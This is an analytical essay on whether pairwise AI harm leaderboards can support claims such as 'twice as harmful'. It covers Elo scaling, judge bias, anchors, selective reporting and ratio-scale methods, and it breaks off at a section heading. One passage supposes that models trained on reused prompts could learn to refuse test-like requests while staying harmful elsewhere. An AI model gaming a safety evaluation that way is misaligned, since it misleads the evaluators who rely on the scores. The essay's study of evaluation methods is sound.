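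An evaluator with only one anchor can't detect a change of unit. Suppose this year's judges are less consistent and every gap is half as large, so that A is 180 points above D instead of 361. An evaluator with both A and D as anchors would notice this and could double the new gaps. The size of a gap also depends on the tasks, not only on the judges. On the games leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon is 1,648 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at chess, but only 329 points above it when all ten games are combined.

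Therefore, when panels of judges differ in consistency, at most the ratio of one score gap to another carries over, and only if changing the panel multiplies every gap by the same factor.

### A judge who guesses

Some kinds of noise don't shrink all gaps equally. Suppose that a careful judge's win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A second judge has the same opinions but stops paying attention in 20% of comparisons and picks a response at random. Half of her guesses favour each system, so if the careful judge's win rate is $P$, hers is

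$$P' = 0.8P + 0.1$$

The table converts her win rates back into Elo gaps. The "true" gaps are the careful judge's, which may not be gaps in harm.

| True gap | Careful judge's win rate | Guessing judge's win rate | Gap that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 61.2% | 79 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 70.8% | 154 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 77.9% | 219 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 82.7% | 272 |

The guessing judge shrinks gaps of 400 and 100 points to 272 and 79, so their ratio falls from 4 to 3.4. Changing the scale's zero or unit can't restore the original ratio. The largest gaps shrink most because the win rate she gives a system can never exceed 90%. In a direct comparison, she can't put one system more than 382 points above another, however harmful it is.

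Anchors don't solve the problem. Suppose two anchors are 400 points apart under the careful judge and 272 apart under the guessing judge, so the evaluator multiplies the guessing judge's gaps by 400/272. A new system that is really 300 points above the lower anchor then comes out 322 points above it if she compares the system only with the lower anchor, and 284 points above it if she compares the system only with the upper one.

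The guessing judge's gaps are also inconsistent, because the two smaller ones, 79 and 219, sum to 298 points, while the largest is 272. In principle this reveals her guessing, but with 400 votes per pair, the 26-point discrepancy has a standard error of about 36 points, so a test of the Bradley–Terry model would usually miss it.

If the evaluator knows that a judge guesses on 20% of pairs, she can correct for it by subtracting 0.1 from each win rate and dividing by 0.8. She could estimate how often a judge guesses by including pairs with an obvious answer, because a judge who gets 10% of those wrong is probably guessing on 20%. The correction assumes that judges guess equally often on every pair. They probably guess more often when comparing two chemistry answers than two insults, so each kind of comparison would need its own correction.

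When there are several anchors, plotting their scores this year against last year's can show how the scale has changed. If the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1, only the zero has moved. A different slope means that the unit has changed too. A curve suggests something like guessing. If the points are scattered more widely than chance would explain, the judges or prompts may be measuring a different quality, and no formula will convert one year's scores into the other's.

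### Position, length and style

When judges favour whichever response they see first, averaging over both orders of presentation stops either system from benefiting but still distorts the gaps between scores. If coming first is worth 200 Elo points, the first of two equally harmful responses wins 76% of the time. After averaging, a true gap of 100 points appears as 74 and a true gap of 400 appears as 322. The ratio between the gaps rises from 4 to 4.4, so position bias can stretch large gaps relative to small ones, whereas guessing compresses them. Adding a term for position to the fitted model avoids this if the bias is the same for every pair.

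A preference for long answers can be harder to detect. If it adds a fixed bonus to every response from a wordy system, the scores remain additive and the model fits as well as before, but the wordy system's score is wrong. An evaluator can add a term for the difference in length to the model, and Chatbot Arena's organisers have made similar adjustments for style. With harm, though, length may be part of what judges ought to notice. A longer recipe for a poison may be more dangerous because it leaves out fewer steps, and adjusting for length would then remove some of the harm from the score.

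Biases like these differ between judges, so replacing the judge can change the order of a leaderboard. Kargi and Salinas give an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general response quality on which a model judge compares each system with a fixed rival. Gemini 2.5 came second with a win rate of 79.0% under one judge, and eighth with 49.1% under another. In Elo points, it went from 230 above the rival to 6 below. The published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points because they covered the choice of prompts and other sampling error, but not the choice of judge.

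### When near-copies join the leaderboard

Adding new systems can change the scores of old ones even if the judges and prompts stay the same. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three players. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but the win rates are far from additive.

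If each pair plays equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 221 Elo points above C and predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues report that with ten copies of B, A's lead over C falls to 98 points and its predicted win rate to about 63%, even though A still beats C 90% of the time. (A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons gives 88 points and 62%.)

This happens because A and C each now have eleven rivals, ten of which are copies of B. The fitted scores have to match win totals, so they mostly reflect how A and C do against B. Those results alone would put A 35 points above B and B 14 points above C. As the number of copies grows, A's lead over C therefore falls towards 49 points.

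Adding copies of a player can also change the ranking. In the earlier three-player game, player 2 got the highest score even though player 1 usually beat both of the others. With eight copies of player 2 instead of one, player 1 gets the highest score.

None of this happens if the Bradley–Terry model fits. Our four systems with strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 keep those strengths if ten copies of B join them, because the same strengths still reproduce every win rate. The extra comparisons only reduce sampling error. An evaluator can check the fit by refitting the scores with each family of similar models counted as one system. If the other scores move by more than sampling error would explain, Bradley–Terry does not fit and the gaps between scores depend on which systems were included.

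Developers often release several versions of a model at once, so near-copies are common. Lanctot and colleagues recommend replacing Elo scores with rules from voting theory, and list three whose results near-copies cannot distort: ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries. The maximal lotteries method finds a random mix of systems that no other mix beats on average in majority contests. All three methods protect the ranking but do not measure how far apart the systems are, which is a sensible trade for an evaluator who needs only an order.

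### Who enters, who leaves and which votes count

Entrants may also choose which of their scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied about 2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by general quality, and found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

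If a company tests many versions of a model and reports only the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if the versions are identical. With 27 identical versions and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. On a safety leaderboard, a company could make its model look less harmful this way. Anchors wouldn't reveal the inflation, because it affects only the companies that select their results.

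Singh and colleagues also found that access to the site's data helps developers tune models to its prompts. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points against the fixed rival. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but if a safety evaluator reuses her prompts, models could in the same way learn to refuse requests that resemble her test while remaining just as harmful elsewhere.

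Of the site's 243 public models, 205 had stopped appearing without an announcement, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model's score comes from older prompts and rivals, so comparing it with a new model's score requires a chain of intermediate comparisons. If the win rates aren't additive, the result depends on which chain is used. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and complained about how rarely they appeared, but their recommendation to publish every score permanently still seems right.

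A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even if nobody manipulates the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting two Chatbot Arena votes, 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

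Upsets strongly influence a Bradley–Terry fit because a vote has more effect the further its result is from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss counts against it almost twice as much as a loss to an equal rival (0.95 against 0.5). But deleting two votes out of tens of thousands can reverse the order of two models only if their scores are almost tied. Huang and colleagues looked for the most influential votes, and deleting two at random would rarely have the same effect. Their example is a good reason not to announce a winner when the leading scores are this close, but it is not evidence that the larger gaps are wrong.

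### Calibrating model judges

Kargi and Salinas tried to give model judges the same unit as human voters. They had eight open models each judge about 25,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 55 systems. The judges saw each pair of responses in both orders and marked each response out of ten on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The usual method turns the average marks into a win, a loss or a tie, so a response that leads 9 to 8 gets the same full win as one that leads 8 to 2.

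Scores from those wins and losses ranked the systems much as humans did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. The distances between scores were less accurate. The average error was 46 Elo points, and every judge tended to overrate strong systems and underrate weak ones. The judges ran at temperature zero, so a slight but steady preference counted as a certain win, whereas human voters with the same slight preference would often have disagreed.

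The proposed remedy replaces each verdict with a probability. If $s$ is the first response's lead in average marks, it counts as winning

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

of a comparison. With $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of 1 point counts as 62% of a win and a lead of 6 points as 95%. Kargi and Salinas chose $\beta$ for each judge to match human votes, excluding all votes on the system they were about to score. The average error fell from 46 to 18 points, and the rankings hardly changed.

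They also used conformal prediction to give each score a margin of error based on the judge's past errors. For each system with a human score, the method divides the judge's error by an estimate of the sampling error. It then finds a multiplier large enough to cover about 90% of those systems and applies it to the new system. Typical intervals were 74 to 143 points wide, compared with 132 to 261 for ordinary wins and losses, and contained the human score at least 92% of the time.

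The margins carried over less well to other data. When Kargi and Salinas applied them unchanged, the margins contained the human score only 71% of the time on a newer set of Arena votes and 82% of the time on a French-language site. Recalculating the multiplier from human votes on the new data raised both figures to about 94%. An evaluator who changes the prompts or the pool of systems therefore needs some new human votes before trusting the margins.

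Calibration also needs a judge whose marks are informative. On the French data, the marks of two Qwen models barely predicted how often humans would agree with them. Calibration reduced the models' average error but worsened their rankings, and one model's rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.58. That model gave a different verdict on 47% of comparisons when the responses swapped places. Evaluators can check for this warning sign without human votes.

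This method makes the gaps between a model judge's scores resemble human gaps, whether or not human disagreement reflects the size of the difference. If the human voters guess, the calibrated scores will reproduce the compression that guessing causes. The votes were about general quality, so a safety evaluator would have to collect human verdicts on harm and refit $\beta$.

### Frozen anchors for new entrants

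To keep their games leaderboard steady as it grew from 23 models to 39, Plomecka and colleagues used 15 unchanged models as anchors and held their average rating at 165.49 points. Their other convention puts the weakest model at zero. With GPT-6 Luna added at the bottom, that convention would have set the zero 78 points higher on the anchored scale, lowering every rating by 78 points.

With the average frozen, the 15 anchors kept nearly the same order. Only 2 of the 105 pairs swapped places, and no model moved by more than one rank. But individual ratings changed by −27.0 to +19.2 points. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 while GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62 to 81, so the gap between them shrank from 248 to 202. The published 95% intervals for GPT-5.5 before and after don't overlap, because they account for chance in the games played but not for a change of rivals.

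Across all 15 anchors, the gaps between ratings shrank by about 14% on average. The evaluator could correct for that by changing the unit, but individual ratings would still differ from the old ones by about 8 points on average, partly because of chance. Freezing the anchors' average rating fixes only the scale's zero point. If the old ratings have to stay comparable, it would be safer to freeze every anchor's rating and estimate only the new model's, although this keeps any errors in the old ratings and hides signs that the scale no longer fits.

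The choice of opponents also affects new entrants. To save money, the leaderboard's software schedules fewer games between two models once it is clear which is stronger. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and re-entering it under this rule. The three strongest models were rated 61 to 71 points below their full ratings, and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker ones, was rated 22 points above its full rating. The new rating was roughly 0.76 times the full rating plus 44 points.

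Chance was not the cause, since replacing the simulated results with their expected values moved the final ratings by at most 2.5 points. The simulated schedule gave each returning model more games against close opponents and fewer against distant ones than it had originally played. This mattered only because one rating per model did not fit all ten games, as two models' ratings differed by 235 points on average within a single game but by only 92 on the combined scale. A safety evaluator who adds systems over time should therefore decide in advance which anchors each new system meets, on which prompts and how often, and use the same plan for every new system.

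## What further judgements could justify "twice as harmful"?

Frozen anchors can keep a leaderboard's zero fixed from year to year, but the evaluator still chose that zero. To say that A is twice as harmful as B, she needs a zero that means no harm. She also needs evidence about ratios of harm, which win rates can't provide because strengths and their logarithms fit the same win rates equally well. She could get that evidence by combining harms, as one combines weights on a balance, or by asking judges for ratios and testing whether their answers behave like ratios.

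Several methods ask for more than a verdict on which response is worse:

| Method | What someone judges or counts | What it measures if its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Combining harms | How many mild responses are together as harmful as one severe response | Harm, on a ratio scale |
| Comparing gaps | Whether one step adds as much harm as another | Harm, on an interval scale |
| Gambles | Whether a certain harm is better than a chance of a worse one | Utility under risk, on an interval scale |
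| Willingness to pay | How much money a better response is worth | The value of an improvement |
| Magnitude production | Which response is twice as harmful as this one | Harm, on a ratio scale |
| Direct rating | A mark from 1 to 9 | Order, and possibly more |
| Incident counts | How many incidents happened | Number of incidents, on an absolute scale |

### Weighing harms against each other

Measuring mass on a pan balance is an example of extensive measurement. If $a \circ b$ stands for $a$ and $b$ combined, the numbers must be positive, respect the order and satisfy

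$$f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b)$$

Identical copies of one object then serve as a ruler. Luce and Suppes call the series of one copy, two copies, three copies and so on a standard sequence, and compare it to the centimetre marks on a metre stick. A safety evaluator could use a scam message that costs its victim $10, and ask the judge how many copies, each sent to a different person, would be as harmful as one of B's responses. If the judge says 20 for B's response and 40 for A's, then A's is twice as harmful. The zero of this scale is fixed, because an empty bundle adds no harm.

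This works only if harms combine as weights do. Four of the conditions are testable, and harm could break any of them:

| Condition | What it requires | How harm could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | $a \circ b \sim b \circ a$ | Persuading someone to stop a medicine and then selling them a fake cure may do more damage than the reverse |
| Associativity | $(a \circ b) \circ c \sim a \circ (b \circ c)$ | A judge who averages harms instead of adding them gets different results from different groupings |
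| Monotonicity | $a \succsim b$ exactly when $a \circ c \succsim b \circ c$ | Half a poison recipe may be no worse than an insult until someone adds the other half |
| Positivity | $a \circ a \succ a$ | Giving the same person the same recipe twice adds nothing |

Sending every response to a different person solves the problem of the repeated recipe, but two people with half a recipe each could still meet and combine them. Even simple sensations can fail these tests. Luce and Suppes mention experiments, then unpublished, in which combining the loudness of two tones, one in each ear, was rarely, if ever, commutative.

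A failure of associativity would not rule out a ratio scale. Luce and Suppes report that Michael Cohen and Louis Narens found that dropping this condition still leaves a ratio scale, but with a different rule of combination in place of addition. On such a scale, something "twice as harmful" as a given item would not necessarily be as harmful as two of that item combined.

The same judgements can also support two ratio scales that disagree. Suppose that A's response creates a 75% chance of at least one attack, that B's creates a 50% chance, and that the risks are independent. Two of B's responses together create a 75% chance, so they are as bad as one of A's. Probabilities combine by the rule

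$$P(a \circ b) = P(a) + P(b) - P(a)P(b)$$

and on this scale A's response is 1.5 times as harmful as B's. The quantity $-\ln(1 - P)$ simply adds, and it is 1.39 for A and 0.69 for B, which makes A's response twice as harmful. Luce and Suppes discuss a formula of this kind in utility theory and conclude that the right scale depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether any attack will happen needs the first scale. The second tells her how many responses like B's would create the same risk as one of A's.

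### Gaps measured from no harm

Comparisons of gaps give at most an interval scale, but adding a harmless response as the zero point can turn it into a ratio scale. If the judge finds that the difference in harm between A's response and B's equals the difference between B's and the harmless one, then A's response is twice as harmful as B's. Win rates against the harmless response would be poor measures of these differences because they would be close to 100% for both A and B.

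The conclusion depends on whether the harmless response really does no harm. Suppose the evaluator treats a refusal as harmless when it does 1 unit of harm, perhaps because some users needed the information in an emergency. If B's response does 3 units and A's does 5, the step from the refusal to B's response equals the step from B's to A's, so she will report that A's is twice as harmful as B's, although the true ratio is 1.67.

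### Choices between gambles

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how choices between gambles can yield more than an order. Write $(g, p; h)$ for a gamble that gives $g$ with probability $p$ and $h$ otherwise. If someone's preferences meet their axioms, she has a utility function that represents those preferences and satisfies

$$U(g, p; h) = p\,U(g) + (1 - p)\,U(h)$$

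To apply this to harm, an evaluator asks a judge to choose between B's response for certain and a gamble that gives A's response with probability $p$ and a harmless one otherwise. If the judge is indifferent at $p = 1/2$, the harm of B's response is halfway between that of the harmless response and that of A's. If the harmless response is scored as zero harm, A's response is then twice as harmful as B's.

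The evaluator can check whether the answers are consistent. If B is as bad as a 50% chance of A, and C is as bad as a 50% chance of B, then C should be as bad as a 25% chance of A. People may well fail such checks. Luce and Suppes describe a long research programme in which psychologists' experiments cast doubt on the theory or its axioms, and theorists changed the theory to fit the results.

Even if a judge passes every check, her choices reveal her utility under risk, which may differ from the amount of harm. Suppose A's response kills two people and B's kills one. An official who especially fears the worse outcome might find a 40% chance of A as bad as B for certain, which makes A 2.5 times as bad on her utility scale. Her choices are consistent, but the 2.5 combines the number of deaths with her attitude to risk.

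### Exchange rates from fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied utility theory to the preferences of AI models. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of written outcomes from a set of 500, and fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has its own average utility and spread. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o, since superseded, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

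This is a surprisingly strong claim, because Mazeika and colleagues themselves say that preferences determine utilities only up to changes that preserve order. The figure of ten comes from a second step. For each kind of good $X$, such as lives in one country, they fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then looked for quantities of two goods with the same utility. Setting the curves for $X$ and $Y$ equal gives

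$$N_Y = e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a_Y}\, N_X^{\,a_X/a_Y}$$

The ten is therefore a ratio between numbers of lives, not between utilities. If GPT-4o chose "ten American lives" over "one Japanese life" exactly half the time, the exchange rate would depend only on the order of the utilities and a count of lives, since two equal utilities stay equal under any change that preserves order. This would hold even with unequal spreads, because in a Thurstone model two outcomes with equal averages are each chosen half the time.

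Reading the rate from fitted curves also requires the logarithmic curve to hold for both goods over the relevant range. Mazeika and colleagues report that it often fits very well. The slopes $a_X$ and $a_Y$ must be equal too, or the rate will depend on the quantity. The next table compares equal slopes with a Japanese slope that is 20% steeper, on the assumption that one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives.

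| Japanese lives | Equivalent American lives, equal slopes | Equivalent American lives, steeper Japanese slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 158 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,512 |

With the steeper slope, the rate rises from 10 to about 25 American lives per Japanese life, so a single published figure would hide a large variation.

A constant rate of ten means that the model values a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one only if ten lives are worth ten times as much as one. The fitted utilities imply otherwise, because on a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Replacing each utility $U$ with $e^{U/a}$, where $a$ is the common slope, would give values proportional to the number of lives. These values would preserve the order of all the outcomes and would make a Japanese life worth ten times as much as an American one.

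Choices between lotteries could decide between the logarithmic and exponential versions of the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's utility for a lottery with the average utility of its possible outcomes, and found that the difference was smaller in larger models. This is the best evidence in the paper that the spacing of the utilities is meaningful, though the difference may still be too large to ignore. If lottery utilities match these averages on the logarithmic version, they won't match on the exponential one. The exchange rate would still hold, but "ten times as valuable" would not be true of utility. The logarithmic curve also has no zero point, because it falls without limit as the number of lives approaches zero.

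An evaluator could find exchange rates for harm in the same way, by asking how many scam emails are as bad as one poison recipe. To show that the harms add up, she would also need judgements of mixed bundles, such as one recipe plus 50 emails. The exchange-rate experiments compared quantities of one good at a time.

### Willingness to pay

Money is a common unit for measuring improvements. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace one response with a better one. The study collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, mostly about general quality, though some conversations came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The labellers said that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response.

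The prices can distinguish improvements that would get the same simple verdict. In one example, a labeller offered 6.34 to replace the error message "#NAME?" with an answer about data structures. In another, a labeller offered only 0.13 for a slightly more informative explanation of the nuclear family. If the same person named both prices, the first improvement was worth about 49 times as much to them.

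That ratio requires utility to be quasi-linear in money, meaning an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent. Whitfill and Slocum assume this throughout. The labellers also only stated what they would pay, without actually paying. To make labellers comparable, the researchers divided each person's prices by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth but also real differences in concern, since a labeller who thinks most flaws are serious and one who thinks most are trivial end up with the same spread.

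A price measures the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves preferences between models unchanged, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. An evaluator can say that fixing one response matters five times as much as fixing another, even if the prompts differ. To say that one response is five times as harmful as another, she should ask what people would pay to replace each with a harmless one.

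Their most useful experiment tested whether prices on single prompts add up. Labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. Training on the prices favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on verdicts alone. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%, which add up to more than 100% because some labellers had no overall preference. This is good evidence that the prices contain information about size that the verdicts lack, but weaker evidence about ratios, because the outcome was only a choice between two models.

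Two of their other arguments against Bradley–Terry are less convincing. A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with a 56% smaller squared error than one trained on verdicts, but part of that advantage could come from having learned the right unit. They also found that the prices were more tightly bunched than a logistic curve would predict, but Bradley–Terry describes how verdicts on one pair vary and allows the gaps between different pairs to have any distribution.

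### Asking for ratios directly

Stevens, who named the scale types, later asked people to judge ratios of sensation. In magnitude estimation, a listener assigns numbers to sounds. In magnitude production, the experimenter names a number, such as two, and the listener adjusts one sound until it seems twice as loud as another. An evaluator could similarly show a judge one response and a finely graded series of others, and ask her to pick one that is twice as harmful.

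Following an instruction that mentions ratios does not prove that people can judge them. According to Luce and Suppes, Michell regards Stevens's argument as little more than a play on the word "ratio". In 1996 Narens worked out what would have to be true if listeners really did preserve ratios, and derived two predictions that experimenters can test:

- **Commutativity:** doubling and then tripling gives the same result as tripling and then doubling.
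- **Multiplicativity:** doubling and then tripling gives the same result as a single request for "six times".

A judge's choices can satisfy commutativity but not multiplicativity. Suppose that when asked for "twice as harmful" she picks a response with 2.5 times the harm, and when asked for "three times" she picks one with 4 times the harm. Starting from 1 unit of harm, she reaches 10 units whichever instruction comes first. But if she picks a response with 8 units rather than 10 when asked for "six times", multiplicativity fails. In Narens's theory, commutativity and some technical conditions are enough for a ratio scale, but the numbers in the instructions can be taken literally only if multiplicativity also holds.

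Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000), in *Empirical evaluation of axioms fundamental to Stevens's ratio-scaling approach*, ran both tests on loudness. Their listeners' adjustments were consistent with commutativity but, according to Luce and Suppes, unambiguously violated multiplicativity. If judgements of harm followed the same pattern, the evaluator would have a ratio scale on which a judge's "twice as harmful" stood for some fixed ratio other than 2. She could estimate the other ratios from that one, but she could not treat any of the judge's numbers as the actual ratio.

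More fundamentally, people may not distinguish ratios from differences at all. In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson conjectured that people perceive only "a single quantitative relation" between two stimuli, whether the experimenter asks about ratios or differences. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) explain that an experimenter who treats this relation as a ratio will then derive a scale exponentially related to the one derived by treating it as a difference. From the same answers, an evaluator who assumes differences could score our four systems 3, 2, 1 and 0, while one who assumes ratios could score them 8, 4, 2 and 1.

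The conjecture can be tested by asking judges to rank pairs of responses by difference in harm and then by ratio, and comparing the two orders. Suppose four responses do 9, 6, 3 and 1 units of harm. The difference between the first two (3) is larger than the difference between the last two (2), but their ratio is smaller (1.5 against 3). A judge who can make both comparisons should therefore rank the first pair higher by difference and lower by ratio.

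Elmasian and Birnbaum (1984) cite experiments on several kinds of sensation, including the shade of grey papers, and conclude that people probably made the same comparison whether they were asked to judge ratios or differences. Critics simulated data from two operations and showed how an analyst might wrongly find only one. According to Birnbaum (1980), Clairice Veit, who ran the experiment on grey papers, replied that analysing those data with her own method gave the correct diagnosis. *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison* (2018) describes earlier results as mixed.

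Judgements of harm might be different, because people can reason about deaths and financial losses in a way they can't reason about shades of grey. But an evaluator should ask judges about both ratios and differences before publishing a claim that one response is "three times as harmful" as another. If judges rank the pairs in the same order for both questions, even where ratios and differences should give different orders, the word "times" adds no information.

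### Marks from 1 to 9

Asking a model to mark each response separately takes much less effort, but the ratios between the marks depend on an arbitrary choice of where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 9, a mark of 8 is twice a mark of 4. If the scale ran from 0 to 8 instead, the same two marks would be 7 and 3.

AI models also use such scales unevenly. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) had five open models rate political texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as fear of immigration and negativity towards opponents. The models' ratings clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. A step from 1 to 8 may therefore reflect the model's habit of choosing certain numbers more than a large difference between texts.

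Different models also bunched their marks in different places. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 for fear of immigration to 0.90 for negative advertisements. When agreement is as low as 0.08, averaging two judges' marks does not produce a common unit.

Licht and colleagues got better results by using the probability the model assigned to every possible mark, not just its favourite. If a model gives 8 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 10%, the text scores

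$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 5 = 7.4$$

These averages matched human verdicts better than both the raw marks and the models' pairwise judgements did. But the human verdicts were also pairwise, so a good match shows mainly that the averages put texts in the right order. Averaging also assumes that the steps between marks are equal. The study did not cover harm, and its models date from 2024.

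### Where should zero be?

Some comparison sites let judges say that both responses are bad, which could help to locate a zero. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons of AI-generated research ideas and could answer "A Wins", "B Wins", "Tie" or "Both Bad". The main analysis counts "Both Bad" as a draw, which discards any information about the ideas' absolute quality.

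As a check, they treated each "Both Bad" vote as two losses to an imaginary idea of acceptable quality. The ranking for overall quality barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.9991. This is unsurprising because "Both Bad" votes were rare. On average, they made up 0.4% of comparisons for the top six systems and 4.5% for the bottom six.

The imaginary idea could in principle mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ideas, but these votes can't locate it. It wins every comparison, so no finite Bradley–Terry score fits it. As its score rises, its wins become certain whatever the other ideas' scores are, so the "Both Bad" votes stop affecting those scores, which amounts to leaving the votes out. Adding a "Both Acceptable" option would give the imaginary idea some losses and make its position measurable.

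Dai and colleagues (2023) obtained a boundary more directly in *Safe RLHF*, a method for training assistants with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Their crowdworkers said which of two responses was more harmful and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. Training pushes the harm score above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. Two unsafe responses therefore get different scores from two safe ones, even if judges find it equally hard to say which response in each pair is more harmful.

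This zero marks the limit of what the labellers consider safe, not the absence of harm. If the speed limit is 60 and two cars are travelling at 80 and 100, the second exceeds the limit by twice as much but is not going twice as fast. Similarly, if equal differences in score represent equal differences in harm, a score of 4 is twice as far over the safety limit as a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as harmful. A stricter labelling policy would move the limit and change the ratio between the scores.

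For claims about amounts of harm, a better zero point is what would have happened if the user had never asked. A response that prevents an injury would then score below zero, and a refusal that leaves someone without urgent medical advice could score above it. This zero is meaningful, but judges would have to estimate what the user would otherwise have done.

### Counting incidents

An evaluator who can count harms doesn't need to ask judges about ratios, because counts form an absolute scale. If investigators link 20 injuries to system X and 10 to system Y, X has caused twice as many known injuries.

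Y may be more harmful per conversation even though X has more known injuries in total. If X had 10 million conversations and Y had 1 million, the rates are 2 and 10 injuries per million, so a conversation with Y was five times as likely to lead to a known injury. A buyer choosing between the systems would therefore worry more about Y, though a regulator concerned with total damage might still worry more about X. Both ratios also depend on how many injuries investigators missed. If they found half of X's injuries but only a quarter of Y's, the real totals are equal.

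Incidents also differ in severity, but a simple count gives an insult the same weight as a poisoning. The evaluator can count one kind of harm at a time, or measure losses in a common unit such as dollars. To combine insults with poisonings, she has to judge how many insults are as bad as one poisoning, and the total is justified only to the extent that this judgement is.

Serious incidents are rare, so chance has a large effect on ratios of their counts. If X and Y have equal exposure and the incidents are independent, counts of 20 and 10 give a ratio of 2 with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.3. With 80 and 40 incidents, the interval would still run from about 1.4 to 2.9.

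## Which conclusions may be drawn from published scores?

Few evaluators count incidents or test whether judges can compare ratios of harm. Most publish fitted scores and leave readers to work out which conclusions they support. The table lists six claims that readers might base on these scores. A claim marked "sound" is sound only for the judges and prompts in the evaluation.

| Claim | Scale it needs | What to check | Verdict |
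|---|---|---|---|
| "A was judged more harmful than B" | None for a single pair, only a count. Ordinal for a whole list | Sampling error and order of presentation. For a list, cycles as well | Usually sound |
| "A will be judged more harmful in 64% of comparisons" | Difference scale, with a fixed link function | Whether the model predicts win rates that it was not fitted to | Sound as a forecast if it does |
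| "The gap has halved" | Interval | Whether the unit stayed the same, and whether win rates are additive | Sound about scores, unproven about harm |
| "Harm fell by 20%" | Ratio | Whether zero means no harm, and whether anyone has evidence about ratios | Unsupported by pairwise scores alone |
| "The score is below the release threshold" | Ordinal, if the threshold is an item on the scale | Whether that item is fixed, and why it counts as acceptable | Sound as a comparison with that item, but no proof of safety |
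| "Harm rises linearly with model size" | Interval for harm | Whether equal score gaps mean equal differences in harm | Unsupported, because another scale bends the line |

If A leads B by 100 Elo points, the forecast is that A will win 64% of their comparisons. If judges compared A and B directly, the observed win rate is better evidence than the forecast. The forecast is most useful for a pair that nobody compared, but in that case it depends entirely on additivity.

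Whether a gap has halved depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that A led B by 400 Elo points last year and leads by 200 this year, with the same judges and prompts. The Elo gap has halved, but A's win rate against B has fallen from 91% to 76%, and its strength has fallen from ten times B's to about three times. Elo scores are the right ones to subtract if pairs with the same win rate should count as equally far apart. Concluding that the gap in harm has halved also requires judgements to be equally noisy for every pair.

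Percentage changes are worse, because for Elo scores they also depend on where the evaluator set zero. A fall from 1,500 to 1,200 is a 20% drop in Elo score but an 82% drop in strength.

A system that fails a numerical release threshold can later pass it without changing. Suppose a regulator blocks any system scoring above 1,500 for harmfulness, and the evaluator keeps the average score at 1,500. Among our four example systems, B scores 1,560 and fails. If a fifth system joins, 400 points above A, keeping the average at 1,500 lowers B's score to 1,444, and B passes. Tying the threshold to a stored set of responses would prevent this, because adding a system would not change B's position relative to those responses. The regulator would still need a separate reason to think that the responses are safe enough.

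The claim about model size fails for a different reason. Suppose D, C, B and A have 10, 20, 30 and 40 billion parameters. Their Elo scores rise by 120 points at each step, so they form a straight line when plotted against size. Their strengths are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which form a curve. Both sets of numbers fit the same win rates. "Harm rises in proportion to size" is an even stronger claim. Suppes and Zinnes show that a law of proportionality between two ratio scales still holds after a change of units, because only the constant in the law changes. No change in the constant can make up for moving the zero point, so the law has no fixed meaning if harm is measured on an interval scale.

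### Averaging over categories of hazard

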